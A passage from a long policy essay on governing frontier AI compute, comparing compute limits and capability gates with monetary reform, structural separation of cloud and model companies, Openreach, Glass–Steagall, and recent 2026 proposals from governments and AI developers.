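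Imports could increase China's compute supply much faster than domestic production could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. How well an American limit worked would therefore depend heavily on export policy, which the compute issuer might not control.

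These substitutes affect the two halves of the separation differently:

| Substitute | Can the issuer still control quantity? | Can allocators still control uses? |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient algorithms | Less each year | Yes, until useful training fits on untracked chips |
| Extra inference | Yes, if the limit covers all compute | They cannot keep training separate from use |
| Distillation | It can delay the first model but hardly its imitators | Only weakly |
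| Open weights | It can limit the number of running copies | No |
| Many sites | Only if it tracks nearly all chips | Only for tracked chips |
| Foreign capacity | Only by international agreement | No |

### Which countermeasures carry over?

A ban on large training runs outside licensed data centres would be a fairly direct counterpart to Kumhof's ban on private money. Governments could probably enforce it for new chips, because so few factories make them. Barnett recommends requiring each new chip to verify its location before it will work. The ban would be harder to enforce for chips already in private hands, especially if smugglers had left no records of them.

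Incentives to use public money also have counterparts for AI compute. A government could offer faster approval to developers that train on licensed hardware, or tax relief to companies that install their chips in licensed data centres. Barnett suggests encouraging small buyers to rent from cloud companies instead of owning chips, which would keep the hardware in fewer places. These measures could work reasonably well on companies that want to operate openly.

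The equivalent of refusing private money for taxes would be for government agencies to refuse to use models trained outside the system. A commercial developer could lose an important customer, but its model would be just as capable. The equivalent of denying deposit insurance would be to refuse to rescue such a developer or to cap its liability. This would be even weaker, because a downloaded model would keep working without anyone's guarantee.

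The constructed design already has a version of the rules on maturity mismatch, since operators and allocators cannot promise units they do not hold. Regulators could enforce this rule by comparing promises with capacity. But the rule would not restrict the substitutes in the table, because none of them is a promise of future compute.

Algorithms and released weights are the hardest cases, because both are information that people can copy. Barnett argues that governments would need to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. They could enforce this by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Enforcement is easier while fairly few people can advance the frontier, as is still the case, but automated research would make restrictions on people much less effective.

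This would be far more intrusive than anything on Kumhof's list. Simons considered free discussion essential to scientific progress, so he might well have thought it would do more harm than the leak. It also would not deal with released weights. The capability gate would still have to do that, and it needs authority over every developer able to produce a dangerous model.

### How much time could a leaky limit buy?

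Even a temporary limit can be useful. It could give governments time to test models, software companies time to repair weaknesses that new models might exploit, and developers time to protect their weights better.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about 5-fold a year. If efficiency also rises 10-fold a year, effective compute grows 50-fold a year. If an issuer froze training compute at its present level, effective compute would still grow 10-fold a year from efficiency alone, so a 50-fold increase would take roughly 1.7 years (log 50 ÷ log 10) instead of one.

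| Efficiency gain a year | Time needed for 12 months' normal progress |
|---|---|
| 2× | 40 months |
| 10× | 20 months |
| 50× | 17 months |

Epoch AI's best guess, then, implies that the freeze would cause a delay of about eight months for every year of progress. That is substantial for a limit that doesn't restrict algorithms. The delay could be longer if better algorithms need growing amounts of compute, or shorter if scarce chips led developers to work harder on efficiency, much as the 1844 Act encouraged deposit banking.

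The result also depends on which developers the limit covers. Suppose the issuer slows the leading developers but not their followers, who are four months behind and continue at the normal rate. The leaders would make only about seven months' normal progress in a year, so the followers would catch up in about ten months. After that, the limit would no longer delay the most capable models.

This is probably too pessimistic, because followers learn from the leaders' models and papers, so they might slow down too. Even so, a limit on one country's leading companies could gain much less time than the table suggests. If the limit covered everyone, followers would slow down with the leaders, and the four-month lag would grow to nearly seven months.

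The order in which governments act also matters. Simons wanted to reduce near-monies before fixing the quantity of money. For compute, that would mean tracking chips and securing weights before relying on a limit. Barnett recommends starting early because governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. It would be difficult to locate chips after years of untracked sales and almost impossible to withdraw a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

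## What would it cost to split compute suppliers from model companies?

Structural separation bars one company from owning two specified stages of a supply chain. American law has used it often, as in a 1906 act that stopped railways from owning coal mines. Three recent proposals would apply it to AI by separating compute supply from model development. None would limit the quantity of compute or create allocators, so they cover only one part of the constructed design, the rule that data-centre operators may not build their own models.

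### Where would the line run?

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), by Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University's Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, includes the text of a bill aimed at companies that rent out computing hardware and the basic tools for building software on it. Twelve months after becoming law, the bill would bar these companies from owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops or sells AI models, AI applications or other finished cloud software. It would also bar the two sides from sharing directors or staff.

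Ramzanali's main concern is conflicts of interest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two thirds of the cloud market, and they supply, compete with and invest in the same AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, and any company harmed by a violation could sue for three times its losses.

The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists policy options but does not estimate their cost. Lawmakers could keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (large general-purpose models), make the big technology companies sell their cloud businesses, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wants to prevent dominant firms from abusing their position. The paper does not specify which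 agency would enforce these measures.

A second Vanderbilt paper, *After the AI Crash* (2026), proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that split American banks. Companies that develop AI models, or software that uses AI, could not own data centres, chip businesses or power plants. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud and its chip division, Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in AI developers, and SpaceX would have to undo its merger with xAI. The aim is to stop speculation about AI models from driving up orders for chips and data centres. Under the proposal, a statute would impose the split, and a new agency would administer other rules for digital markets.

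| Proposal | What it would divide | Enforcer | Harm it targets | Could a developer keep its own data centres? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramzanali's bill | Cloud services from models and applications | Federal agencies, states and private lawsuits | Conflicts of interest | Yes, if it did not sell cloud services |
| AI Now Institute | Several possible lines | Not specified | Abuse of dominance | Depends on the option |
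| *After the AI Crash* | AI software from all hardware | Congress sets the rule, and a new agency handles related rules | Financial fragility | No |

The difference shown in the last column greatly changes how much compute each proposal would affect. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers used the equivalent of about 6.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. *After the AI Crash* would change the owner or user of about 3.2 million of these, because Google, Meta and SpaceX would each have to give up either their chips or their models. Ramzanali's bill would affect at most 2.2 million, because it would leave out Meta, which builds data centres mainly for itself.

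This exemption for private data centres also gives companies that both lease out chips and build models a reason to stop leasing. SpaceX could probably comply with the bill by ending its leases to Anthropic and other developers and using the chips for its own models. Independent developers, whom the bill is meant to protect, could then lose a major supplier.

The definition of "beneficial interest" also needs work. It includes access to a company's "competitively sensitive information", and a cloud supplier can learn a lot about a developer's plans from the capacity the developer orders. A court might therefore decide that an ordinary supply contract breaks the rule. Ramzanali told Baratta in an interview for *The American Prospect* that the text was a "starting point". The rule in *After the AI Crash* is broader still. Taken literally, it would stop a bank that writes its own AI-assisted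 software from owning a server room.

### Would a competition remedy make AI safer?

These proposals deal with unfair competition and financial risk but cover dangerous models in little depth. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali calls AI powerful but "normal", a view he shares with the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Someone who holds that view has less reason to design a cloud law around catastrophic misuse.

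Ramzanali's bill would have the Commerce Department finalise its 2024 proposal for cloud companies to check foreign customers' identities, but drop the part about reporting large training runs. A capability gate could use some of the information in those reports. Civil society groups had objected that the reports did not address proven risks and would be hard to administer.

Separation could still help with safety in two ways. Unlike Google, an independent cloud company would have no model to protect, which would make its records of training runs more trustworthy. Separation might also slow the growth of frontier compute. *After the AI Crash* argues that independent chip and cloud companies would have much less reason to subsidise developers, who would need to persuade more outside investors to fund them. But investors would judge whether a model would make money, so the slowdown would not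 necessarily affect the most dangerous projects.

Separation would change little about who decides what a model is used for. OpenAI and Anthropic already choose how to use most of the chips they lease, and splitting Google would put DeepMind in roughly the same position as Anthropic. A cloud company with no models of its own would have no commercial reason to prefer a careful developer to a reckless one that paid the same price.

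The bill could make the problem worse by forbidding cloud companies to discriminate among "similarly situated" users in access, price or quality of service. Ramzanali's explanation limits this rule to customers seeking "lawful and reasonable use", but the section of the bill that forbids discrimination omits those words. If a cloud company refused a training run because it thought the model would be dangerous, the developer could sue for triple damages. It could argue that it was in the same position as any other customer, because American law does not generally require developers to pass a safety test. Elon Musk's idea of supplying compute only to AI companies that take the right steps would carry a similar legal risk.

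### The case for leaving partnerships alone

Jonathan Barnett makes the opposing case in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, is not the Barnett who wrote MIRI's *The Closing Window*. He argues that partnerships between technology platforms and AI developers most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, since platforms are good at supplying capital and computing infrastructure and developers are good at innovation.

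His main example is Microsoft's commitment to invest about $13 billion in OpenAI, starting with $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI was losing money and had no proven business model. Venture capital funds might not have risked so much, and a company at that stage could hardly have sold shares to the public. Without Microsoft, he suggests, OpenAI might still be a little-known startup.

A supplier can harm competition by keeping a developer for itself, so Jonathan Barnett looks at whether these deals are exclusive. Microsoft was originally OpenAI's only cloud provider. In January 2025 it exchanged that position for a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer it new cloud work first. It gave up that right in October 2025. By then OpenAI also had cloud contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, and Microsoft had invested in competing developers such as Mistral and Inflection.

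He also counted investments by 13 large technology companies from July 2019 to December 2025. The totals add up to 648 AI companies, most of which make applications or tools. Alphabet had invested in 136 companies, only two of which develop foundation models. This makes it less likely that the investors were trying to buy up the supply of models.

The evidence on exclusivity is good, but the investment counts are weaker evidence. They measure how widely the platforms invested, but not whether partnerships lowered costs or improved models. A stake in one leading developer can also matter more than stakes in a hundred small ones. The article also gives two figures for the number of AI companies Microsoft has invested in, 25 in a table and about 96 in the text. Jonathan Barnett calls the analysis "inherently tentative" because the market is so young.

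His argument also applies better to some proposals than to others. Microsoft and OpenAI divide the labour as two separate companies, which structural separation would allow. Ramzanali's bill and *After the AI Crash* would both let cloud companies keep selling compute to developers, but the developers would lose much of the investment that comes with it. That loss would have been serious for OpenAI in 2019. It would matter less to Anthropic now, with its large revenue and a public share sale on the way, but a new developer could still be in OpenAI's old position.

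Jonathan Barnett warns that obstructing partnerships could drive model development inside the platforms, because nobody else could pay for it. This would be a real danger if regulators blocked Amazon from investing in Anthropic but let Google keep DeepMind, and a much smaller one if Google had to split as well. A partial separation might therefore be worse than none. The Chicago Plan had a similar weakness, since safe deposit banks could make runs on ordinary banks worse if the two existed side by side.

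### Designing chips and models together

Google can design a chip for the models it expects to train, and can adjust those models to suit the chip. Its engineers can share secret plans because they work for the same company. A split could make this harder, because the chip company would also serve competing developers and a model company might hesitate to share its plans. The chip company might also hesitate to design a chip for one customer, who could switch suppliers before it was ready.

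Separate companies can still do some of this work together. Microsoft designed its Maia 100 chip in partnership with OpenAI, and Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon. But these partners had unusually close ties, including large investments that a strict separation might forbid.

No published estimate seems to put a price on losing joint design, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose it would make DeepMind's chips 10 per cent less productive. To match the 1.58 million H100 equivalents it was using at the end of 2025, DeepMind would need:

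1.58 million ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.76 million

The additional 176,000 chips would cost about $1.8 billion a quarter, or $7 billion a year, at the constructed design's price of roughly $100 million a quarter for 10,000 chips. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and the true figure could be far lower, particularly if the companies found good ways to cooperate by contract.

The cost also depends on which businesses the law separates. *After the AI Crash* puts chip design on the hardware side, so Google could not keep both its chip designers and Gemini. Under Ramzanali's bill, Alphabet could sell its cloud business and perhaps keep chip design with its AI lab.

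Shareholders might not lose from a split. They would receive shares in the new company or the proceeds of selling it, and Ramzanali cites investors and former executives who think the cloud businesses would be worth more on their own. Some customers, for example, avoid buying from a competitor and might come back to an independent supplier. But a higher share price would not prove that the split had made computing cheaper, because investors might expect the independent company to charge more.

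### Electricity: changing who runs the plants

Until the late 1990s, local utilities in most of the United States decided which power plants in their area should run. Suppose one utility ran its own plant at $50 per megawatt-hour while a neighbour's idle plant could have supplied the power for $30. Buying 100 megawatt-hours from the neighbour would have saved $2,000, but somebody had to notice the opportunity and arrange the trade.

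Federal reforms that began in 1996 encouraged regions to make this decision through central auctions run by independent grid operators. Plant owners submit bids for the next day, and the operator generally chooses the cheapest plants whose power the lines can carry. The operator does not own the plants or the lines.

Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, measured how switching to auctions affected costs. Sixty local control areas switched at different times between 1999 and 2012. Cicala used hourly data on demand, output and plants' costs to compare the change in costs in areas that had switched with the change over the same period in areas that had not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed costs everywhere at once, such as a rise in the price of gas.

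Auctions cut production costs by 5 per cent. Areas traded 25 per cent more electricity, and the savings from that trade rose by 55 per cent. The cost of running plants when cheaper ones were available fell by 16 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Market failures vs. regulatory shortcomings* (2022) estimates the total saving at $3 billion to $5 billion a year.

This is the best evidence from any of the three industries, because so many areas switched at different times. But it measures the effect of changing who chose which plants to run, and many utilities still owned both plants and power lines afterward. An independent operator could therefore improve how an industry uses its equipment without requiring owners to sell it.

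For compute, the lesson applies best to the auctions in the constructed design. A common market might allow companies that are short of chips to use those that now stand idle in another company's data centre. That would be good for customers, but it would also increase the computing power in use, some of which could go to dangerous training runs.

### Openreach, the nearest case

BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, is the closest match to a company like Google. It owned the local lines that competing broadband companies needed and also sold broadband to the public, so it had a reason to give competitors worse service than its own retail business. Google likewise supplies compute to Anthropic while competing with it, and both industries need heavy investment in equipment. The electricity reforms, by contrast, mainly dealt with poor coordination among utilities, and Glass–Steagall dealt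 with banks that sold securities.

In 2005 Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, had BT put its local network into a division called Openreach, which had to give all broadband companies equal access. Under this arrangement, called functional separation, Openreach ran its own operations but still belonged to BT. In 2017 Openreach became a legally separate company within the BT group, with its own staff. BT has never had to sell it, so the case can't show what full separation of ownership would do.

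*Did Separating Openreach from British Telecom Benefit Consumers?* (*World Competition*, 2015), an econometric study of the first ten years of functional separation, found that it lowered prices in the short run. But Britain fell behind comparable countries in building next-generation networks, and people bought less broadband than the study's model predicted. The study concludes that the long-run harm outweighed the benefit of lower prices.

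The study's finding about prices is easier to accept than its overall verdict. Britain differed from other countries in many ways besides Openreach, and the study says only that the long-run losses "may be vastly greater" than the gains. But Britain did start slowly on fibre. FiberCop, an Italian network company, reports that fibre all the way to the home or building accounted for 2 per cent of British broadband subscriptions, while connections that still relied on copper telephone lines accounted for 78 per cent.

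Ofcom responded to slow investment by asking for more separation, hoping that a more independent Openreach would build more fibre. Cadman (2019) doubted that legal separation would have any direct effect, since it did not change what fibre cost to build or how many people would pay for it. Compass Lexecon complained that Ofcom had never assessed the cost of legal separation. The consultants were working for BT, but their question about cost was fair.

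Fibre has reached most British homes since the 2017 reform. It is hard to say how much legal separation contributed, because new companies were also building competing networks and Ofcom changed its price rules.

Compute differs from telephone lines in two important ways. A developer that gets bad terms from Google can try Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX, whereas most broadband companies had no alternative to BT's lines, so the case for separating compute is weaker. AI chips also need replacing within years, while a copper line can last for decades, so a split that discouraged investment would affect the supply of compute much sooner. Slower investment hurts broadband customers. In AI, it might benefit someone who wants frontier models to advance more slowly, but an accidental shortage of compute would hold back medical research as well as dangerous training runs.

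### What did Glass–Steagall achieve?

The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which help companies sell shares and bonds. J. P. Morgan & Co. had to split into JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. The Chicago Plan would have separated money creation from lending, but under Glass–Steagall commercial banks continued to create money by lending.

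One reason for the law was the fear that a bank would sell the public bad bonds to help a borrower repay its own loan. Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan tested this in *Is the Glass–Steagall Act Justified?* (1994). They compared securities that commercial banks had sold in the 1920s with similar ones sold by independent investment banks, and found that the commercial banks' securities defaulted less often. Investors seem to have been wary of the conflict of interest, which pushed banks towards selling safer securities.

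This is good evidence against one argument for the split, but it does not test the argument in *After the AI Crash* that linked businesses spread financial trouble to one another. The calmer decades after 1933 cannot settle that question either, because the Glass–Steagall Act also created federal deposit insurance. Some people blame the 2008 crisis on Congress's 1999 repeal of the act's main restrictions on common ownership, but Lehman Brothers, whose failure did so much damage, was primarily an investment bank, which the act would have allowed.

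*After the AI Crash* also points to IBM, which began selling software separately from its computers in 1969 under pressure from antitrust lawsuits. The paper credits this decision with starting the modern software industry. But IBM still made both products, and the Justice Department gave up seeking a full break-up after 13 years, so the example supports a milder remedy than the one the paper proposes.

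### Would equal access be enough?

An equal-access rule lets a company own both stages of a supply chain but requires it to treat competitors as it treats itself. BT had to supply Openreach's products to every broadband company on the same terms as its own retail business. Cadman argues that this rule already prevented BT from gaining a strategic advantage by investing in its network, because its competitors could use every improvement too.

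Ramzanali's bill contains such a rule for cloud companies. They could not favour their own businesses or partners when capacity was scarce, and they would have to publish their prices and priority policies. The bill would also ban volume discounts, and this ban could make very large supply contracts less attractive. Ramzanali thinks the rule would work without structural separation, though he would prefer both.

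Two model companies can pay the same price for compute but bear different costs if one belongs to the supplier. Suppose a chip-hour costs Google $2 to supply, and it charges both Anthropic and DeepMind $3. If each uses a million hours, each pays $3 million, but DeepMind's payment stays within the group, so its compute costs the group only $2 million. Google could raise the price to $4 and collect another $1 million from Anthropic, while DeepMind's higher payment would cost the group nothing. Competition from other cloud companies would limit such increases, but in a shortage a regulator might have to.

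Shortages also make it hard to define equal treatment. Suppose Google has 100 units, DeepMind and Anthropic each want 60, and smaller developers want 30 between them. If everyone gets the same proportion of what they ask for, the large developers receive 40 units each and the small ones share 20. But if Anthropic exaggerates and asks for 90, it gets 50, leaving DeepMind with about 33 and the small ones with about 17. An auction would discourage exaggeration, but Google could outbid everyone because it would be paying itself.

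| | Full separation | Equal access |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's reason to favour its own models | Removed | Remains |
| Joint design within one company | Lost if chips and models must separate | Continues |
| Suppliers' investments in developers | Mostly forbidden | Allowed, but cannot buy better terms |
| Regulator's work | Mostly at the start | Continuous monitoring |
| Control over dangerous uses | None | None, and suppliers may find it harder to refuse customers |

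Full separation is simpler to police because a regulator can see who owns a company more easily than it can judge thousands of decisions about capacity. Ofcom needed a special unit to monitor Openreach even after legal separation. But a break-up is much harder to reverse. European Union rules from 2009 allowed regulators to impose even functional separation only when other remedies had failed, according to *United Kingdom*, a case study of the BT reforms. Trying other remedies first seems sensible for compute too, because the benefits of a break-up are uncertain and nobody has measured its costs. If the only purpose is to get reliable records of training runs, outside audits of Google's data centres might do nearly as well.

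Equal access could also apply to models. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, describe what happened to Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool relied on Anthropic's models. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access, and executives said they did not want to help their main competitor. Anthropic also had its own coding tool. Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid developers to discriminate unreasonably among similar customers, which would stop a developer from using access to its model to harm a competitor.

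They accept that a developer may have good reasons to refuse someone access, for example to keep a model from terrorists. A rule for compute would need a similar safety exception. The law could state that a developer whose model has failed a capability test is not "similarly situated" to one whose model has passed, and protect suppliers from lawsuits for refusing to run the failed model. Suppliers could then refuse dangerous work without gaining an excuse to shut out competitors, as long as someone other than the supplier decided which models had failed.

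## Who should run the gate, and should a fixed rule bind them?

Henry Simons wanted the people who controlled money to carry out a simple rule written into law, with no discretion over basic policy. A capability gate also needs someone to run it, and most of the 2026 proposals leave the important decisions to somebody's judgement.

### Simons's case for a rule

Simons argued in his 1936 article *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy* that businesses can't plan if the value of money depends on what officials will decide next. Contracts last for years, so every investment becomes partly a bet on officials' future opinions. He also thought a democracy should delegate discretionary power sparingly, and that money was a particularly bad place to delegate it.

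He liked the idea of a fixed quantity of money because it was simple and definite. By 1936 he no longer recommended it for immediate use, partly because of near-monies and partly because people change how quickly they spend:

total spending = quantity of money × times each dollar changes hands in a year

If $1,000 changes hands five times a year, total spending is $5,000. If frightened people hold on to their money and it changes hands only four times, spending falls to $4,000. An authority that must keep the quantity of money at $1,000 can do nothing to offset the fall.

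For the time being, Simons preferred a rule requiring the authority to keep a price index stable. The difficulty was choosing which prices to include. Simons wanted an index that responded quickly, because with a slow one the authority would either act too late or have to guess where prices were heading, which would bring back discretion. But the prices that move fastest, such as those of farm products, also move for reasons unrelated to money. If wheat makes up half of an index and a bad harvest raises its price by 20 per cent, the index rises by 10 per cent, and the authority must withdraw money from an economy that is already short of food.

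Simons accepted an imperfect rule because he thought many different rules would work about equally well once people had come to rely on them. That is plausible for money, since people can adjust their prices and contracts to whatever the rule produces, but it is a poor guide to AI safety. A model that can design a pathogen is no less dangerous once developers are used to the gate that let it through.

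His argument about planning applies better. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, gives a recent example. After Anthropic released its model Fable 5, new Commerce Department export controls forced it to switch the model off. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A developer planning its next model could not have learned from either case how to avoid the same treatment.

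### A fourth power of government

In his 2026 presentation, Kumhof proposes that a "fourth power" of government issue money, alongside the legislature, the executive and the courts. It would have constitutional independence like that of the US Supreme Court, so that neither politicians nor private interests could press it to create too much money.

Independence protects an issuer of money from political pressure, while a fixed rule limits its discretion. Supreme Court justices, for example, are independent but still rely heavily on their own judgement. An issuer with the same protection could resist a president who wanted a boom before an election, but it could also persist in its own mistakes for years. In Kumhof's model, the authorities set interest rates by formula, but constitutional independence would not by itself require a real authority to do so.

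The protection Kumhof wants for money would also be hard to give a new AI agency in the United States. Thomas notes that, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. An ordinary law therefore can't provide that protection. A constitutional amendment could, but three quarters of the states would have to approve it.

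Kumhof responds to the fear of political control over credit by arguing that the government would affect only the price of credit. A compute issuer could make much the same argument if it auctioned its units. Whoever runs a capability gate could not, because they would have to approve or reject particular models. The gate therefore needs more protection against political abuse than the issuer does. But it is also harder to insulate from politics, because running it requires classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that only the government has.

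### Gates that leave the decision to developers

Under the June executive order, the National Security Agency sets the classified threshold and decides which models reach it. The government pays for its own tests. The agency earns nothing from a release, although it may have its own uses for early access to a model that is good at hacking. The developer can legally release the model whatever the tests find. The threshold is a kind of rule, but because it is secret, it does little to make the agency's decisions predictable.

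The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, leaves even more to developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies both choose what to release and gain from releasing it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework legally binding, which would matter more than any of its current commitments.

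OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated the day Trump signed the June order, would make testing compulsory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not approve or block a model. The developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

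Publishing the findings would put some pressure on a developer, particularly if customers or courts took notice. But the plan also sets a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose developers submit ten models in a year and CAISI has enough staff to test six on time. Developers could release the other four untested, so Congress could weaken the gate just by cutting CAISI's budget. OpenAI does ask Congress to fund CAISI properly first and to make evaluations compulsory only when CAISI is ready.

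Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess highly capable models that developers use internally, but the compulsory test would come only before public release. A developer could therefore use a model for research for months before the next assessment.

### Power to block

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give the government legal authority to block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Companies that broke the law would pay penalties tied to their worldwide revenue, with higher penalties for repeated violations.

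The requirements would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A company can easily work out whether it meets these fixed conditions, but whether its model gets through the gate depends on a judgement about whether the model poses a "significant risk". Anthropic also wants safeguards against misuse of the blocking power, and suggests that governments could start with a lighter approach.

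Anthropic's chief executive went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement.
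5. Governments and companies pace the development of frontier AI.

The government could block risky training as well as deployment. This would let a gate act before a dangerous set of weights existed.

The speed limit comes closest to one of Simons's rules. Amodei suggests that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already adopted a voluntary 14-day wait. If a developer finished such a model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of AI research for about 8 per cent of the time, and a 90-day wait for about half. Anyone with access to the company's records could check the number of days, but someone would still have to decide when a model was "much stronger" than the last.

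### A regulator that the industry helps to run

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have all backed a similar body for AI. Thomas works out the details that their versions leave open.

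Every developer that has a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to follow the body's rules. The body's staff would test models, including those for internal use only, before developers could deploy them. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. The agency would approve the body's rules, and could write its own if the body responded too slowly or inadequately. Compute providers would pay a levy to fund the body and pass the cost on to their customers.

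Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, which is more than Congress normally lets agencies pay. Still, the sum is small for this industry. Hiring 300 of them would cost the body $300 million a year. The issuer in the constructed design sells 400 units a year at about $100 million each, so a levy of 0.75 per cent on those sales would cover their pay.

| Gate | Who decides on release? | Who pays for the checks? | Does the decider gain from approval? | Rule or judgement? |
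|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Developer, after a voluntary government test | Government | Yes | Secret threshold for the test, then the developer's judgement |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Yes | Developer's judgement |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer, after a compulsory test | Government for tests, developer for yearly audits | Yes | Fixed deadline, then the developer's judgement |
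| Anthropic's framework | Developer, unless the government blocks it | Developer engages at least one evaluator | Developer does, government has no direct gain | Fixed conditions for coverage, judgement about risk |
| Amodei's principles | Developer, subject to government power to block | Unsettled for evaluators inside the company | Developer does, government has no direct gain | Fixed wait, otherwise mostly judgement |
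| FINRA-style body | The body, subject to appeal | Levy on compute | Industry board members might | Written rules, with judgement in disputed cases |

A government official does not profit directly from approving a model, but may have other reasons to approve it. A president might want good economic news, or an American model that beats a Chinese one. The same official might block a model to punish a company that had criticised the government.

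### Can a guest of the company be independent?

Evaluators who work inside a developer can see far more than outsiders, but they need the company's cooperation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed evidence.

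Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers advance faster. The concern is reasonable, since publishing the details might undo some of the assessment's safety benefit. But without the details, the public cannot check METR's reasoning. A government supervisor with a legal right to the full evidence could check it in private.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators can stay independent without that kind of government power. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires them to. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises jobs for new employees at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator doing similar work for $80,000 has a strong reason to apply. If the company matched that salary, the evaluator would depend on it for their current pay instead of a future job.

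The concern about legal power is persuasive, but the one about pay seems easier to address, because Thomas's proposed levy could fund high salaries without letting any one developer set them.

### A score for how well a model predicts text

Simons's fixed quantity of money gave everyone a number to check. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a number for AI. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure, perplexity, describes how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen before. Suppose the text has *n* tokens, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

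log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = *e*^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the logarithms add up to about −4.16, so the log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give each token a probability of 1/2, for a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

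*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to less than 0.8 for its newest models. These must be log-perplexities, because perplexity can't be less than 1. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, its perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.2. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which would be a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

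Developers would agree not to cross a common limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. He does not propose a number or a start date for the first limit.

A perplexity limit has a big advantage over a limit on compute. A developer with a more efficient training method could reach the limit with fewer chips, but would still have to stop there. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point in favour of perplexity, which is that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

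Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader version on 30 November, with limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest perplexity as a shared measure. Their proposal is not yet a rule. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their post does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

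### The same score for unequal models

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures but finds three problems with basing a limit on pre-training loss (another name for log-perplexity).

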